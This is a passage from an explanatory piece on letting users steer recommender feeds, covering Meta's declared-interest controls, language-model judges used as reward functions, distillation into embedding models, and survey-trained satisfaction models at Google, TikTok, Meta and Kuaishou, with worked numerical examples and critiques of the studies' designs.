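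Instagram showed users at least one matching video later the same day for an average of 79.6% of their newly declared interests, counting only users who went on to watch more than ten videos. One video is a weak test, but for 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest, matching content made up at least 5% of their recommendations.

Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. To measure what the system added, Meta randomly assigned users to five groups. One kept the production system, and the other four lost progressively more of it:

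| Layer removed at each step | Further loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Temporary ranking boosts | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filtering and suppression of unwanted content | No measurable change |
| Retrieval for declared interests | 13.7 points |
| All layers together | 33.5 points |

Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that around 46% of new interests would have received a match without any of these layers. This estimate is rough because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of delivery. People often ask for things the recommender already shows them occasionally.

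The order of removal affects how much of the 33.5-point total each layer appears to contribute, but not the total itself. Meta removed the boosts first, while the reserved positions were still guaranteeing placement, which may have made the boosts look less important. It removed retrieval last, when there were no boosts or reserved positions left to promote what retrieval found. When Meta instead counted matches within the first 16 videos, the three delivery layers contributed almost equally, at 12 to 13 points each.

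These results also depend on what counts as a match, which Meta's own automatic scorer determined. In a separate check, a judge model that took the videos as input rated 87.2% of sampled impressions as on topic, so about one in eight videos served for a declared interest was off topic. Different versions of the judge agreed with human labels on 93% to 98% of 137 test pairs.

### Making removals last

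After a user removes an interest, the ordinary recommender may go on proposing it. Meta's standard filter removes videos by the identifier of their content cluster, so a similar video in another cluster can slip through. A randomised experiment added a penalty for ordinary recommendations that resembled a suppressed interest. Compared with the filter alone, this reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% after one week, 15.3% after two weeks and 24.0% after four weeks.

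The benefit therefore lasted at least four weeks. But these reductions are relative, so suppressed topics could still reappear. For example, if 50% of suppressed interests reappeared on the same day with the filter alone, about 44% would still do so with the penalty.

### Preventing a flood

If a saved preference permanently boosted matching videos, one topic would soon fill the feed. *CLEAR* avoids this by keeping a counter for each user and interest. The counter rises whenever a matching video appears, whether it came from dedicated retrieval or the ordinary recommender, and falls over time. A high count weakens further promotion, and a low count lets the system look for fresh videos. The preference stays in the profile whatever the count. For example, if a user has added both painting and local news, and the morning's feed was full of local news, the system promotes painting next.

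Meta tested this in two experiments. In the first, replacing daily counts with real-time ones and recalibrating the limits reduced an internal measure of "flooding days" by 15.4% over six days. In the second, which ran for seven days, the system no longer excluded interests by age and favoured those with the least recent exposure. The share of active interests for which the user watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by 8.34% relative to the old policy. Both results suggest that the system must keep adjusting after the first matching video to keep a correction in force.

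### What users did with the videos they asked for

Requested videos had a mixed reception. Their like rate was 11.55%, compared with 9.90% for the same users' other recommendations, and their ratio of positive to negative taps on content controls was 6.44, compared with 2.95. But users skipped requested videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent 10% less time on each one.

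This comparison is descriptive because Meta didn't randomly assign videos to the two groups, which may differ in topic, length and position in the feed. Reserved positions, for instance, put some requested videos where they might not otherwise have ranked. Even if the differences are real, a gap between likes and watch time has several possible explanations.

The results also depend on what the recommendations are compared with. Recommendations for declared interests did better on every measure than videos people viewed through Instagram's search, with 1.9 times the like rate, 26% more viewing time and a skip rate 8.4 points lower. A search is also a stated request, but people often scan several results for one particular thing, so quick skips may be normal there.

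### What reaches the model's weights

The controller that applies these edits works only at serving time and doesn't change the recommender's weights. Meta's design retrieves videos for the new interest, and the request affects training only through the user's responses to them, which become ordinary training data. If the base model learns to supply matching videos itself, the controller relies more on those. It resumes dedicated retrieval if the user starts seeing fewer matching videos.

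However, the model learns from the user's responses, not their words. Suppose a user adds "painting" because they want to learn technique. After work, they skip the slow tutorials and watch pranks in which someone ruins a canvas, so the base model may learn that they like pranks. The stored interest will keep bringing in painting videos, but the ordinary recommendations will drift away from what the user wanted.

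The model may learn even less from removals. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that only recommended items receive feedback. A user who suppresses videos of council fights sees few of them and so gives the model little new evidence of disliking them. The model may keep predicting that these videos would hold the user's attention, and they could return if the user lifted the suppression.

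Xu and colleagues also pass the written profile directly to the production ranker as an input. The ranker can then learn how people with a particular stated preference tend to behave. But it is still trained to predict engagement, so a request for calmer news will change its scores only to the extent that the request helps predict what the user will click or watch.

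## Using a language model as the reward function

A ranker that only predicts engagement uses a written request only to predict what the user will click. To reward items for fitting the request itself, the system needs a score for how well each item fits, regardless of whether the user is likely to engage with it. A developer can get this score from a language model acting as a judge, by prompting it with the user's request and an item and asking how well they match. The score then serves as all or part of the reward. This method is easy to set up but hard to do well, because a short request gives the judge little information and a catalogue contains far too many items to score one at a time.

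### Getting a number out of a judge

If a judge answers with a whole number from 1 to 5, many items will tie. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by using the probabilities behind the answer. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for everything it could write next. The team took the probabilities of the answers 1 to 5, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the expected rating:

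v = Σᵣ r · P(r)

If the judge assigns a 20% probability to a rating of 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is 0.6 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.1. A second film with 45% on a 3 and 55% on a 4 scores 3.55, even though 4 is the most likely rating for both. The team also checked that the five ratings together received more than 90% of the probability, since a large share on other words would suggest that the model was not performing the task as intended.

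An ordinary reward model needs training on many human ratings before it is useful. A language model used as a judge needs only a written prompt, so editing the prompt changes the reward. But the model has to infer whatever the prompt leaves out. For example, a user who asks for "less outrage" hasn't said whether an angry speech in a good cause counts, and may not have decided.

### A conversation before the reward

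In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to give the judge a fuller account of what a person means by a value such as respectfulness. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), interviews the person about the value and uses the interview as the judge's instructions. They tested it on simulated agents and driving dilemmas, not recommenders. But IRDA addresses a problem that also affects feedback to recommenders, because people often use a word confidently without having worked out which cases it covers.

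To start the interview, the system sorts recorded agent behaviours into groups of similar ones and shows the user the most typical example from each group, so that a handful of examples can cover a wide range of behaviour. For each example, the user writes a few sentences on whether the agent was respectful and why.

A language model then guesses which features the user is judging by and suggests others. In an example from an earlier version of the work, Blair, Larson and Law's *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a simulated agent picks apples near its neighbours. The system guesses that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests also considering whether it picks up rubbish or takes other agents' apples. The user can accept or reject these suggestions and reassess the first examples.

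In the last stage, the system looks for cases where its judge is unsure. For each behaviour τ in a second pool, it compares the judge's probabilities for the two possible labels:

U(τ) = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, and probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90. The system asks the user to explain the most uncertain case, adds the explanation to the prompt, and repeats until the highest uncertainty falls below a threshold. The reward for any new behaviour is 1 if "respectful" is the more likely label and 0 otherwise. Blair and colleagues call the result a verbal reward model. The language model's weights never change, because everything it has learned about the person is in the conversation, which it processes again before each judgement.

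### Two studies of respect and risk

In the first study, 21 participants watched an agent gather apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and explained what they considered respectful. In the second, nine participants decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone. All participants came from the University of Waterloo. To save time, each went through at most one round of reassessment and one round of uncertain cases.

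After the interview, each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the judges on 20 of them. The main baseline was a judge that received the person's explanations of examples without the reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on the other 30 labels, either one network per person or one for everybody.

| Method | Respectful farming (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
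|---|---|---|
| Judge with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Judge without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farming figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The driving figures are plain accuracy.

Reflection improved the judge in both studies. The gain of 9 points in the first is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 points. The second study had only nine participants, so its gain of 12 points is much less certain, with an interval of 4 to 27 points.

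Whether the language model judge beat a trained network depended on how much people agreed. Participants used 12 different features to decide what was respectful, and only two used the same set, so a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. In the driving study, where eight of the nine participants considered the number of casualties and eight considered traffic law, the networks easily beat the judge. A request like "less outrage" is probably closer to the respect study, but for something most users judge alike, such as whether a video is blurry, a platform would do better to train a network on everyone's labels.

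The interview needed only four examples per person in the farming study and six in the driving study, compared with 30 labels for the networks, but it did not save participants time. The farming dialogue took 16 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 scenarios took less than 14, so 30 labels would take about eight minutes at the same pace. The driving dialogue took over 18 minutes, and about seven minutes of labelling produced a much more accurate model. The comparison slightly favours labelling, because participants had already thought the problem through before they started labelling, but few users would spend even half as long on an interview to fix a feed.

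The interview also led several participants to broaden their idea of respect after considering the system's suggestions. They labelled the test scenarios afterwards, so the baseline may have done worse partly because it relied on explanations that no longer matched their views. If the aim is a reward that people endorse on reflection, this counts in favour of the interview. But a language model chose which alternatives to mention, and a different list might have led to a different definition of respect.

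Work on chatbots has reduced the burden on users by drawing on what they have already written. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) builds a written persona from a user's past conversations. A reward model then uses the persona to score several candidate replies, and the scores provide pairs for preference training. *P-GenRM* (2026) includes a judge that picks the better of two new replies based on a user's self-description and the replies they preferred in the past. A recommender could use the same approach with a preference profile in place of the persona.

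### Translating comments into labels

IRDA's judge processes the conversation again for every behaviour it scores, and Blair and colleagues warn that this could require a prohibitive amount of computation in large-scale training. A less compute-intensive approach uses the language model once per comment, to turn that comment into training data for an ordinary reward model. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) tested this approach in *From Words To Rewards* with 26 people and 772 pieces of feedback.

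Their agent had to cross a 5-by-10 grid, moving only right or up, along a path that only the participants could see. After each attempt, a participant wrote a comment, and GPT-4o received it together with the agent's route and the positions of landmarks such as a clock and a sofa. The model first classified the comment as an evaluation of what the agent had done or a suggestion for next time. It then returned a list of squares, each labelled good or bad. Given "Go above the clock", for instance, it labelled the square above the clock as good.

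The reward model keeps a tally for every square. It starts with half a good label and half a bad one, and its estimate that a square lies on the path is

good / (good + bad)

The estimate starts at 0.5. One good label raises it to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and a second raises it to 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83. The agent then plans the route with the highest total without calling the language model again.

Each experiment allowed four comments. The alternatives included choosing the better of two routes and a method that measures how positive a comment sounds and applies that one score to the whole route. Sentiment is a poor guide when a comment says that the start is good and the end is bad. In these results, "guided" participants had received a short list of instructions on how to phrase their comments:

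| Feedback | Agents that learned the exact path after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Guided comments | 25.5% |
| Unguided comments | 0% |
| Choice between two routes | 0% |
| Sentiment of the comment | 0% |
| True reward for every square visited | 25.0% |

After a single guided comment, the agent's error fell by 42%, more than it did with the true reward. A reward scores only the squares the agent has visited, whereas a person can point to a better square the agent has never tried. Similarly, in a recommender, a click provides evidence about an item already on the screen, while a request like "show me some pottery" applies to videos the system has never offered. By the fourth round, the error was lower with the true reward than with comments, although the final difference was not statistically significant.

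The instructions made a surprisingly large difference. Without them, comments did no better than choosing between two routes. Guided and unguided comments were both about 17 words long, but people without guidance often referred to information the language model didn't have. They mentioned the path itself, or told the agent to go back to its first attempt, which was not in the prompt. Feed users would presumably make similar requests, such as "go back to how it was last week". A platform can't realistically train all its users to write better complaints, so it would have to give the model more context, such as recent feeds and earlier requests.

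Even with guidance, only 70.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7% for labels derived from choices between routes. Replacing GPT-4o with newer language models cut the remaining error by 23% with GPT-4.5 and by 30% with Sonar, a reasoning model.

The team also tried the method on a Rubik's cube, where the goal was an orange X on the front face. With a hand-written reward for each correct square, the learner got stuck with three of the five squares right. With ten comments from a person, it completed the pattern, because the person could see where it was stuck and name the square that needed to change, while a fixed formula can't adapt like this. However, someone has to write a new prompt for every environment, which is easier for a cube with nine visible squares than for a video catalogue.

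### Why a feed can't ask the judge about everything

Carroll and colleagues applied the idea directly to recommendation. In their system, CTRL-Rec, a judge model's rating supplies the request term v(u, i, r), which is combined with the engagement score using the weight w_control. Asking the judge about every item would take too many calls. The film dataset MovieLens would need about 87,000 for a single request, and all of them would have to be repeated if the user reworded it. A thousand people making requests at once over ten million videos would need ten billion calls. Listing all the items in one prompt would make the prompt far too long. As an example of the speeds required, *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) reports that LinkedIn's job search has to score 3.15 million items per second.

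CTRL-Rec uses distillation instead. It trains two embedding models so that the dot product of their outputs approximates the judge's score:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The model f embeds the user and request, and g embeds the item. To get the dot product, the system multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose each list had just two entries, one for how local a video is and one for how angry it is, and that f turned "less outrage, more local news" into (0.8, −0.6). Three videos would then score as follows:

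| Video | g(i) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Calm explainer on the council's budget | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66 |
| Parents shouting about a school closure | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18 |
| Celebrity feud | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.08 − 0.54 = −0.46 |

Real embeddings have many more entries, none of them labelled. The method is fast because g(i) doesn't depend on the request. The system can compute it for the whole catalogue in advance, so a new request requires only one run of f and a large but fast multiplication. The team estimates that with ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, this is at least a hundred million times more efficient than using the judge directly.

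The training data came almost entirely from language models. Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote requests that MovieLens users might plausibly make, in ten categories that included passing moods ("need something short"), standing rules, self-improvement and logical conditions (such as 1990s horror without zombies). Llama 3.1 70B then scored randomly chosen films against the requests. This produced 220,000 judgements, about as many as direct scoring would need for two and a half requests.

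Training on judgements should also help with negation, which plain embeddings handle poorly. The judge gives war films low scores for the request "no war films", and f can learn to produce a vector that points away from them. Carroll and colleagues report in the abstract of their earlier workshop paper that CTRL-Rec outperformed simple embedding-based retrieval.

### What the smaller model loses

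The student can at best reproduce the judge, including its mistakes, and usually does slightly worse. LinkedIn has published some of the best figures on how much worse. They come from a search engine, where every user types a query, but the engineering problem is nearly the same.

*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of models. Large commercial-scale models judge results against a written relevance policy. A model with 8 billion parameters learns to imitate their judgments and grades results from 0 to 4. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement is 0.77 with human graders and 0.81 with the larger models. Its grades train an intermediate teacher, which trains a student with 0.6 billion parameters that reranks the top 250 results in production.

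The team measured ranking quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best results are near the top. On job search, the intermediate teacher scored 0.948 and the final student, which also has to predict clicks and other actions, scored 0.915, a small loss of 3.5%. But the 8-billion-parameter judge supplied the relevance grades, so these scores measure how well the rankings match its grades, which only partly match people's.

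A small model performed much better when its training labels kept the judge's uncertainty. It scored 0.758 when it learned from the grades as separate categories, and 0.842 when the team converted each grade to a probability between 0 and 1, so that a borderline job counted as partly relevant. Carroll and colleagues' expected rating preserves the same kind of information.

Li, He and colleagues' *MixLM* (2025), another LinkedIn system, is a compromise between a full judge and a dot product. One language model compresses each job description in advance into as little as a single embedding. A second model reads that embedding together with the text of the query. Unlike a dot product, it can consider the query and the job jointly, and it doesn't have to reread descriptions that can be 2,000 tokens long. The system handled 75.9 times as many items as a ranker reading the full text, at similar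 quality, which made it possible to use the model for all job-search traffic. Daily active users rose 0.47% in an A/B test.

The dot product has limits that more training data can't remove. Suppose each item's embedding were a single number, and films A, B and C had the values 1, 2 and 3. A positive request vector would rank C first and a negative one would rank A first, so no request could put B on top. Longer embeddings allow many more orderings, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) shows that for any fixed length, some sets of items can never be the top results. The theory doesn't predict which kinds of request will fail, but those that combine several conditions seem likely candidates, because they can pick out films that otherwise have little in common.

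### Reaching items that retrieval would have missed

CTRL-Rec's scoring takes little compute, so the system can compare a request with every item in the catalogue instead of a few dozen retrieved candidates.

Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Give Users the Wheel*, measured how much this helps. They simulated MovieLens users who ask for a different genre from the last film they watched. The target was a film in the requested genre that the user actually watched soon afterwards. A standard recommender chose candidates using only the user's history, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 reranked them according to the request.

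With 20 candidates, the target reached the top ten in 25.3% of cases. It was among the candidates in only 25.4%, so a better language-model judge could have added at most 0.1 percentage points. Increasing the number of candidates to 100 raised the success rate to 53.8%.

Lyu and colleagues' own system, DPR, goes further by adding the request to the vector that the recommender uses to search the catalogue. With DPR, the target reached the top ten in 73.0% of cases. Lyu and colleagues criticise CTRL-Rec for relying on a simple product of two embeddings, which neglects recommenders that model the order in which a person watches things. DPR starts from such a recommender and adjusts its summary of the user's history.

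Requests to avoid something were much harder. DeepSeek-V3 got worse at them as the list grew, because a longer list contained more unwanted films for it to let through. DPR did about as well as a simple genre filter, and slightly worse than the best filter when both used the stronger of the two underlying recommenders. DPR also needed separate components for "more of this" and "less of this". Using one component for both reduced its NDCG by 27% for positive requests and 35% for negative ones. For a request like "no horror", a genre filter is still hard to beat if the catalogue labels the genre correctly. But nobody labels videos for outrage, so a model has to judge them before a filter can remove any.

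### Blending two rankings

Once the system has an engagement score and a request score for every item, it has to combine them. Carroll and colleagues did this by blending ranks, which worked better than adding raw scores:

blended rank = (1 − w) × engagement rank + w × request rank

The item with the lowest result comes first. Here are four items that the two rankings order very differently:

| Item | Engagement rank | Request rank | Blend with w = 0.3 | Blend with w = 0.8 |
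|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With a weight of 0.3 on the request, the order is A, B, C, D, the same as if the user had said nothing. With a weight of 0.8, it is C, D, B, A. Item C ranks first when the weight is above 0.4. Item D can never rank first, because C is above it in both rankings.

Raw scores can go wrong when one set is more spread out than the other. Suppose the same four items have engagement scores of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, and request scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. The ranks are the same as before, but A's engagement score is far above the rest, while the request scores are close together. With a weight of 0.8 on the request, A gets 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.62 and C gets 0.568, so the item that fits the request worst still comes first. C overtakes A only if the weight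 exceeds about 0.85, and that threshold changes for users whose scores are spread differently. With ranks, adjacent items are always one place apart, so the same weight has a more predictable effect.

A drawback of ranks is that they don't show how well each item fits the request. When Carroll and colleagues requested films with a green ogre, CTRL-Rec returned two *Shrek* films followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. The third film is far less relevant than the second, but it is only one place lower in the ranking. A system that kept the raw request scores could detect when it had run out of good matches.

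Carroll and colleagues set w_control to 0.995 in their user study. Engagement can still affect the ranking considerably at this weight if the catalogue is large. If the weight works as in the formula above, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 0.995 / 0.005 = 199 places in the engagement ranking. With 87,000 films, a strong enough engagement rank can lift a film past more than 400 others that fit the request better. Engagement therefore still has a large effect on which of the few hundred best matches are chosen, and a weight tuned on one catalogue may behave differently on a catalogue of another size. The researchers suggest that platforms could tune the weight with A/B tests or let users set it. The choice between these methods also affects whose idea of a good feed prevails.

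### Can requests steer a feed to a chosen target?

The team's first experiment measured how far requests can move recommendations. The team picked two random MovieLens users and tried to make the first user's top ten films resemble the second's. In the baseline, an algorithm searched for the combination of genre and decade filters, like those on the film-rating site Letterboxd, that brought the two lists closest. In the other condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash could also write requests to CTRL-Rec. It compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, saw the result and tried again, up to three times. The team kept the best outcome.

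The distance between the two lists was calculated from their average embeddings. When the lists started far apart, filters alone removed most of this distance. Adding requests cut the remaining distance by up to about 45% for distant pairs and by about 30% for close ones. The number of films the lists shared generally rose too, although it fell for one group of distant pairs.

This shows that words can express differences in taste that filters can't. The result overstates what a person would achieve, because the simulated user was given the exact films to aim for, and a real user wouldn't know them in advance. The condition with requests also had more attempts than the one without, and keeping the best of several attempts tends to improve any result.

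### Nineteen Letterboxd users

In the second experiment, nineteen Letterboxd users supplied their own film ratings and spent eight minutes with each of two versions of a recommender, in varying order. Both versions had genre and decade filters, and one also had CTRL-Rec's text box. Participants could mark each film as "Interested" or "Watched", and they rated each version on a scale from 1 to 7.

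| Measure | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Able to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort required | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% | Yes |

The significance tests adjust for the number of measures. People's ability to say what they wanted improved most. The gains in control and satisfaction were smaller and only just passed the usual threshold for significance. This fits RecBot's tests, where understanding a request was easier than finding the right product.

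The drop in recommendations of films people had already watched is perhaps the most useful result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the interface. A recommender that learns from past ratings tends to suggest films similar to the ones a person has rated, and the person has already seen many of them. Requests led people to less familiar films. One participant kept a request vague to leave room for surprises, and another asked for films to watch with a partner, which no individual viewing history could reveal.

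Carroll and colleagues conclude that CTRL-Rec improved satisfaction without reducing engagement. The data are consistent with that, but a sample of 19 people is too small to rule out a moderate fall in engagement. Clicking "Interested" is also a weak measure of engagement, since it takes little effort and nobody had to watch the film. The same requests might appear more harmful on a platform that earns money from viewing time.

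Other features of the study probably inflated the results. Participants knew which version had the new text box, and some of the improvement in perceived control may come from simply having one. Their average age was 27, and the researchers recruited some of them through university channels and personal connections. People who log films on Letterboxd are probably unusually good at describing what they like. The films were mostly well known, so the language models had probably encountered them in training. A video uploaded an hour ago would be a much harder test, because the item model would have to place it correctly from its content alone.

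Each session also lasted only a few minutes, so the study couldn't test standing preferences such as "never recommend me war films". CTRL-Rec scores each item separately, so it can't handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as half local news and half comedy, or no more than one angry video a day.

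## Training on surveys and explicit complaints

Language models supplied nearly all of CTRL-Rec's training labels. They can estimate whether a film fits a request, but not whether a particular viewer was glad to have watched it. Platforms can ask viewers directly, but few answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the short-video platform Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of these, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. If a ranker trained on clicks and answers together, the clicks would far outweigh the answers. Platforms therefore usually train a separate model on the answers, use it to predict how viewers would have answered about their other views, and feed the predictions to the recommender.

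### Predicting the missing answers

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) included such predictions in the reward of a Google recommender in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning method that makes past recommendations more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The researchers first presented the work at a workshop, posted it publicly in 2022, and reported the same results in a conference version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025).

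The platform asked users to rate a recently viewed item from 1 to 5, and about 2% responded. The team compared over two million of these answers with behaviour. People who had finished the same fraction of an item often gave very different ratings, so watch time couldn't replace the survey.

The recommender already turned each user's history into a list of numbers, and each item into another. The team added a small network, the imputation head, that takes both lists and predicts the probability that the user would give the item a 4 or a 5. The head learns only from answered surveys, but its inputs come from a recommender trained on far more engagement data. The team also prevented the head's errors from changing those inputs, so that a few noisy answers couldn't disturb the rest of the system. The reward is then a product:

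reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction

Multiplying engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. The team got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever that probability was below 0.75. For example, ten minutes of a shouting match with a predicted satisfaction of 0.6 scores 6.0 under plain multiplication, while six minutes of a calm explainer at 0.9 scores 5.4. With the threshold, the shouting match scores zero. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule doesn't let a long watch time make up for low predicted satisfaction. It also deliberately departs from potential-based shaping, which would have left the most engaging policy in place.

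The threshold may work less well for users who rarely give high ratings. The head predicted about as well from the user's state alone as from the item's features alone, which suggests that it partly learned which users tend to rate highly. For users who don't, most items may fall below 0.75, and the recommender would then learn little from what they watch.

Most of the answers were favourable, so a model could have simply predicted that everyone was always satisfied. The team found that counting each unfavourable answer three or five times worked best, then rescaled the predictions to restore the true proportions.

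In a live test lasting over a month, the team changed one of several systems that supply candidates to the ranker. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Because answers were so rare, the team relied mainly on a separate model that also predicted survey responses. By its estimates, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The two models could make the same errors, since both learned from surveys. I find the changes in likes (up 0.53%), dislikes (down 1.11%) and dismissals (down 3.03%) more convincing, because the head had used none of these in training.

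Meta had a similar problem with its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022. To serve people who had given very little feedback of their own, it trained two networks together to predict which button a person would tap. One network produced an embedding of the person from their profile and recent activity, and the other produced an embedding of the post.

### Correcting for who answers

Predictions can spread a bias as easily as a preference. If the people who answer surveys differ from those who don't, a model trained on the answers will apply the first group's tastes to everyone. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok corrects for this. A second model predicts how likely each user is to answer, and each answer then counts in inverse proportion to that probability. In this invented example, 10,000 people receive a survey:

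| Group | People surveyed | Share who answer | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Reluctant | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 45 | 100 |

A simple count gives 125 satisfied answers out of 190, or 66%. Weighting the answers gives (80 × 10 + 45 × 100) / 10,000 = 53%, which is correct if the reluctant people who answered resemble those who didn't.

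That condition may not hold. TikTok's model relies heavily on how often a user has answered before, which identifies the users who answer often but not when they are most likely to answer. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspected that people tend to answer when they especially liked an item. If so, two users with the same inputs to the model may differ in how much they liked the item, which is what the survey measures, and no weighting by past behaviour can correct for that difference.

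TikTok also asks some users whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if they object, why. Reasons include the video being hateful, spammy, sexually suggestive or uninteresting. The model predicts each reason separately, and each prediction has its own weight in the ranking score, so the platform can penalise hateful videos more heavily than uninteresting ones. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%.

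Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler survey, which asks randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests. Meta weights the answers for sampling and non-response, then trains a light model on top of the main ranker's existing predictions. The table compares this model with the rule of thumb Meta had used to identify matches. Precision is the share of predicted matches that were real, and recall is the share of real matches the model found.

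| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches, so always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model was clearly more accurate than that, but more than a third of its predicted matches were still wrong.

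In an A/B test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also used the model's predictions as training labels for retrieval, so survey answers can affect which videos reach the ranker. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports gains in engagement and retention from another survey-based model, which adjusts scores in a social media platform's final ranking stage.

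### Giving rare answers their own parameters

Kuaishou's ranker learns continuously from live data. Li and colleagues argue that a separately trained satisfaction model can't keep up with new survey answers. This criticism doesn't fit Google's system very well, because its head and policy trained together on data less than a day old. But Kuaishou's design, EASQ, goes further in using the answers to train the ranker directly.

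In the questionnaire, viewers answer "Are you satisfied with this video?" with "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The last option keeps people from guessing. The question appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have seen enough to judge.

EASQ uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a separate set of parameters on these answers. LoRA adds two small matrices alongside a large layer, and their product adjusts the layer's output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices might contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so a small number of answers can train them. Above these layers, one branch of the network predicts preferences from behaviour and another predicts satisfaction. Each branch can use what the other has learned, but EASQ blocks training updates between them, so millions of clicks can't overwrite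 the satisfaction adjustment and a few answers can't destabilise the main ranker.

The training objective has three parts:

L = L_main + λ₁ L_satis + λ₂ L_DPO

L_main teaches the main ranker to order pairs of videos as behaviour suggests, and L_satis teaches the satisfaction branch to order pairs as the answers suggest. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other two parts count. The last part transfers the answers to the main ranker, in a form borrowed from DPO:

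L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(ŷ⁺/ŝ⁺) − log(ŷ⁻/ŝ⁻)])

ŷ is the main ranker's score and ŝ is the satisfaction branch's score. The plus sign marks the video with the better answer, and the minus sign marks the other. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The satisfaction branch replaces ordinary DPO's frozen model, which would soon be out of date here.

The loss falls as the main ranker separates the two videos more clearly. The correction is slightly stronger when the satisfaction branch separates them more than the main ranker does. If the satisfaction branch scores the pair 0.8 and 0.2 while the main ranker scores both 0.5, the correction is about 7% stronger than if both branches had scored the videos equally. For scores in this range, the loss works much like an ordinary ranking loss on the questionnaire answers. A frozen reference would also keep the ranker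 from drifting too far. Here that depends on L_main, which may be why results got worse when the team set λ₂ too high.

In offline tests, the team rebuilt Google's imputation method on the same base model. EASQ scored 0.373 against 0.348 on ranking quality (NDCG for the top five videos) in one part of the app, and 0.378 against 0.355 in another. A seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of the main traffic gave these results:

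| Measure | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and watch time on Kuaishou both rose, at least over one week. But EASQ doesn't correct for differences between users who answer the survey and those who don't. Its timing rule also means that users who swipe away from a video after three seconds usually aren't asked about it. The answers therefore miss many of the videos people like least, and the ranker has to learn about those from the swipes.

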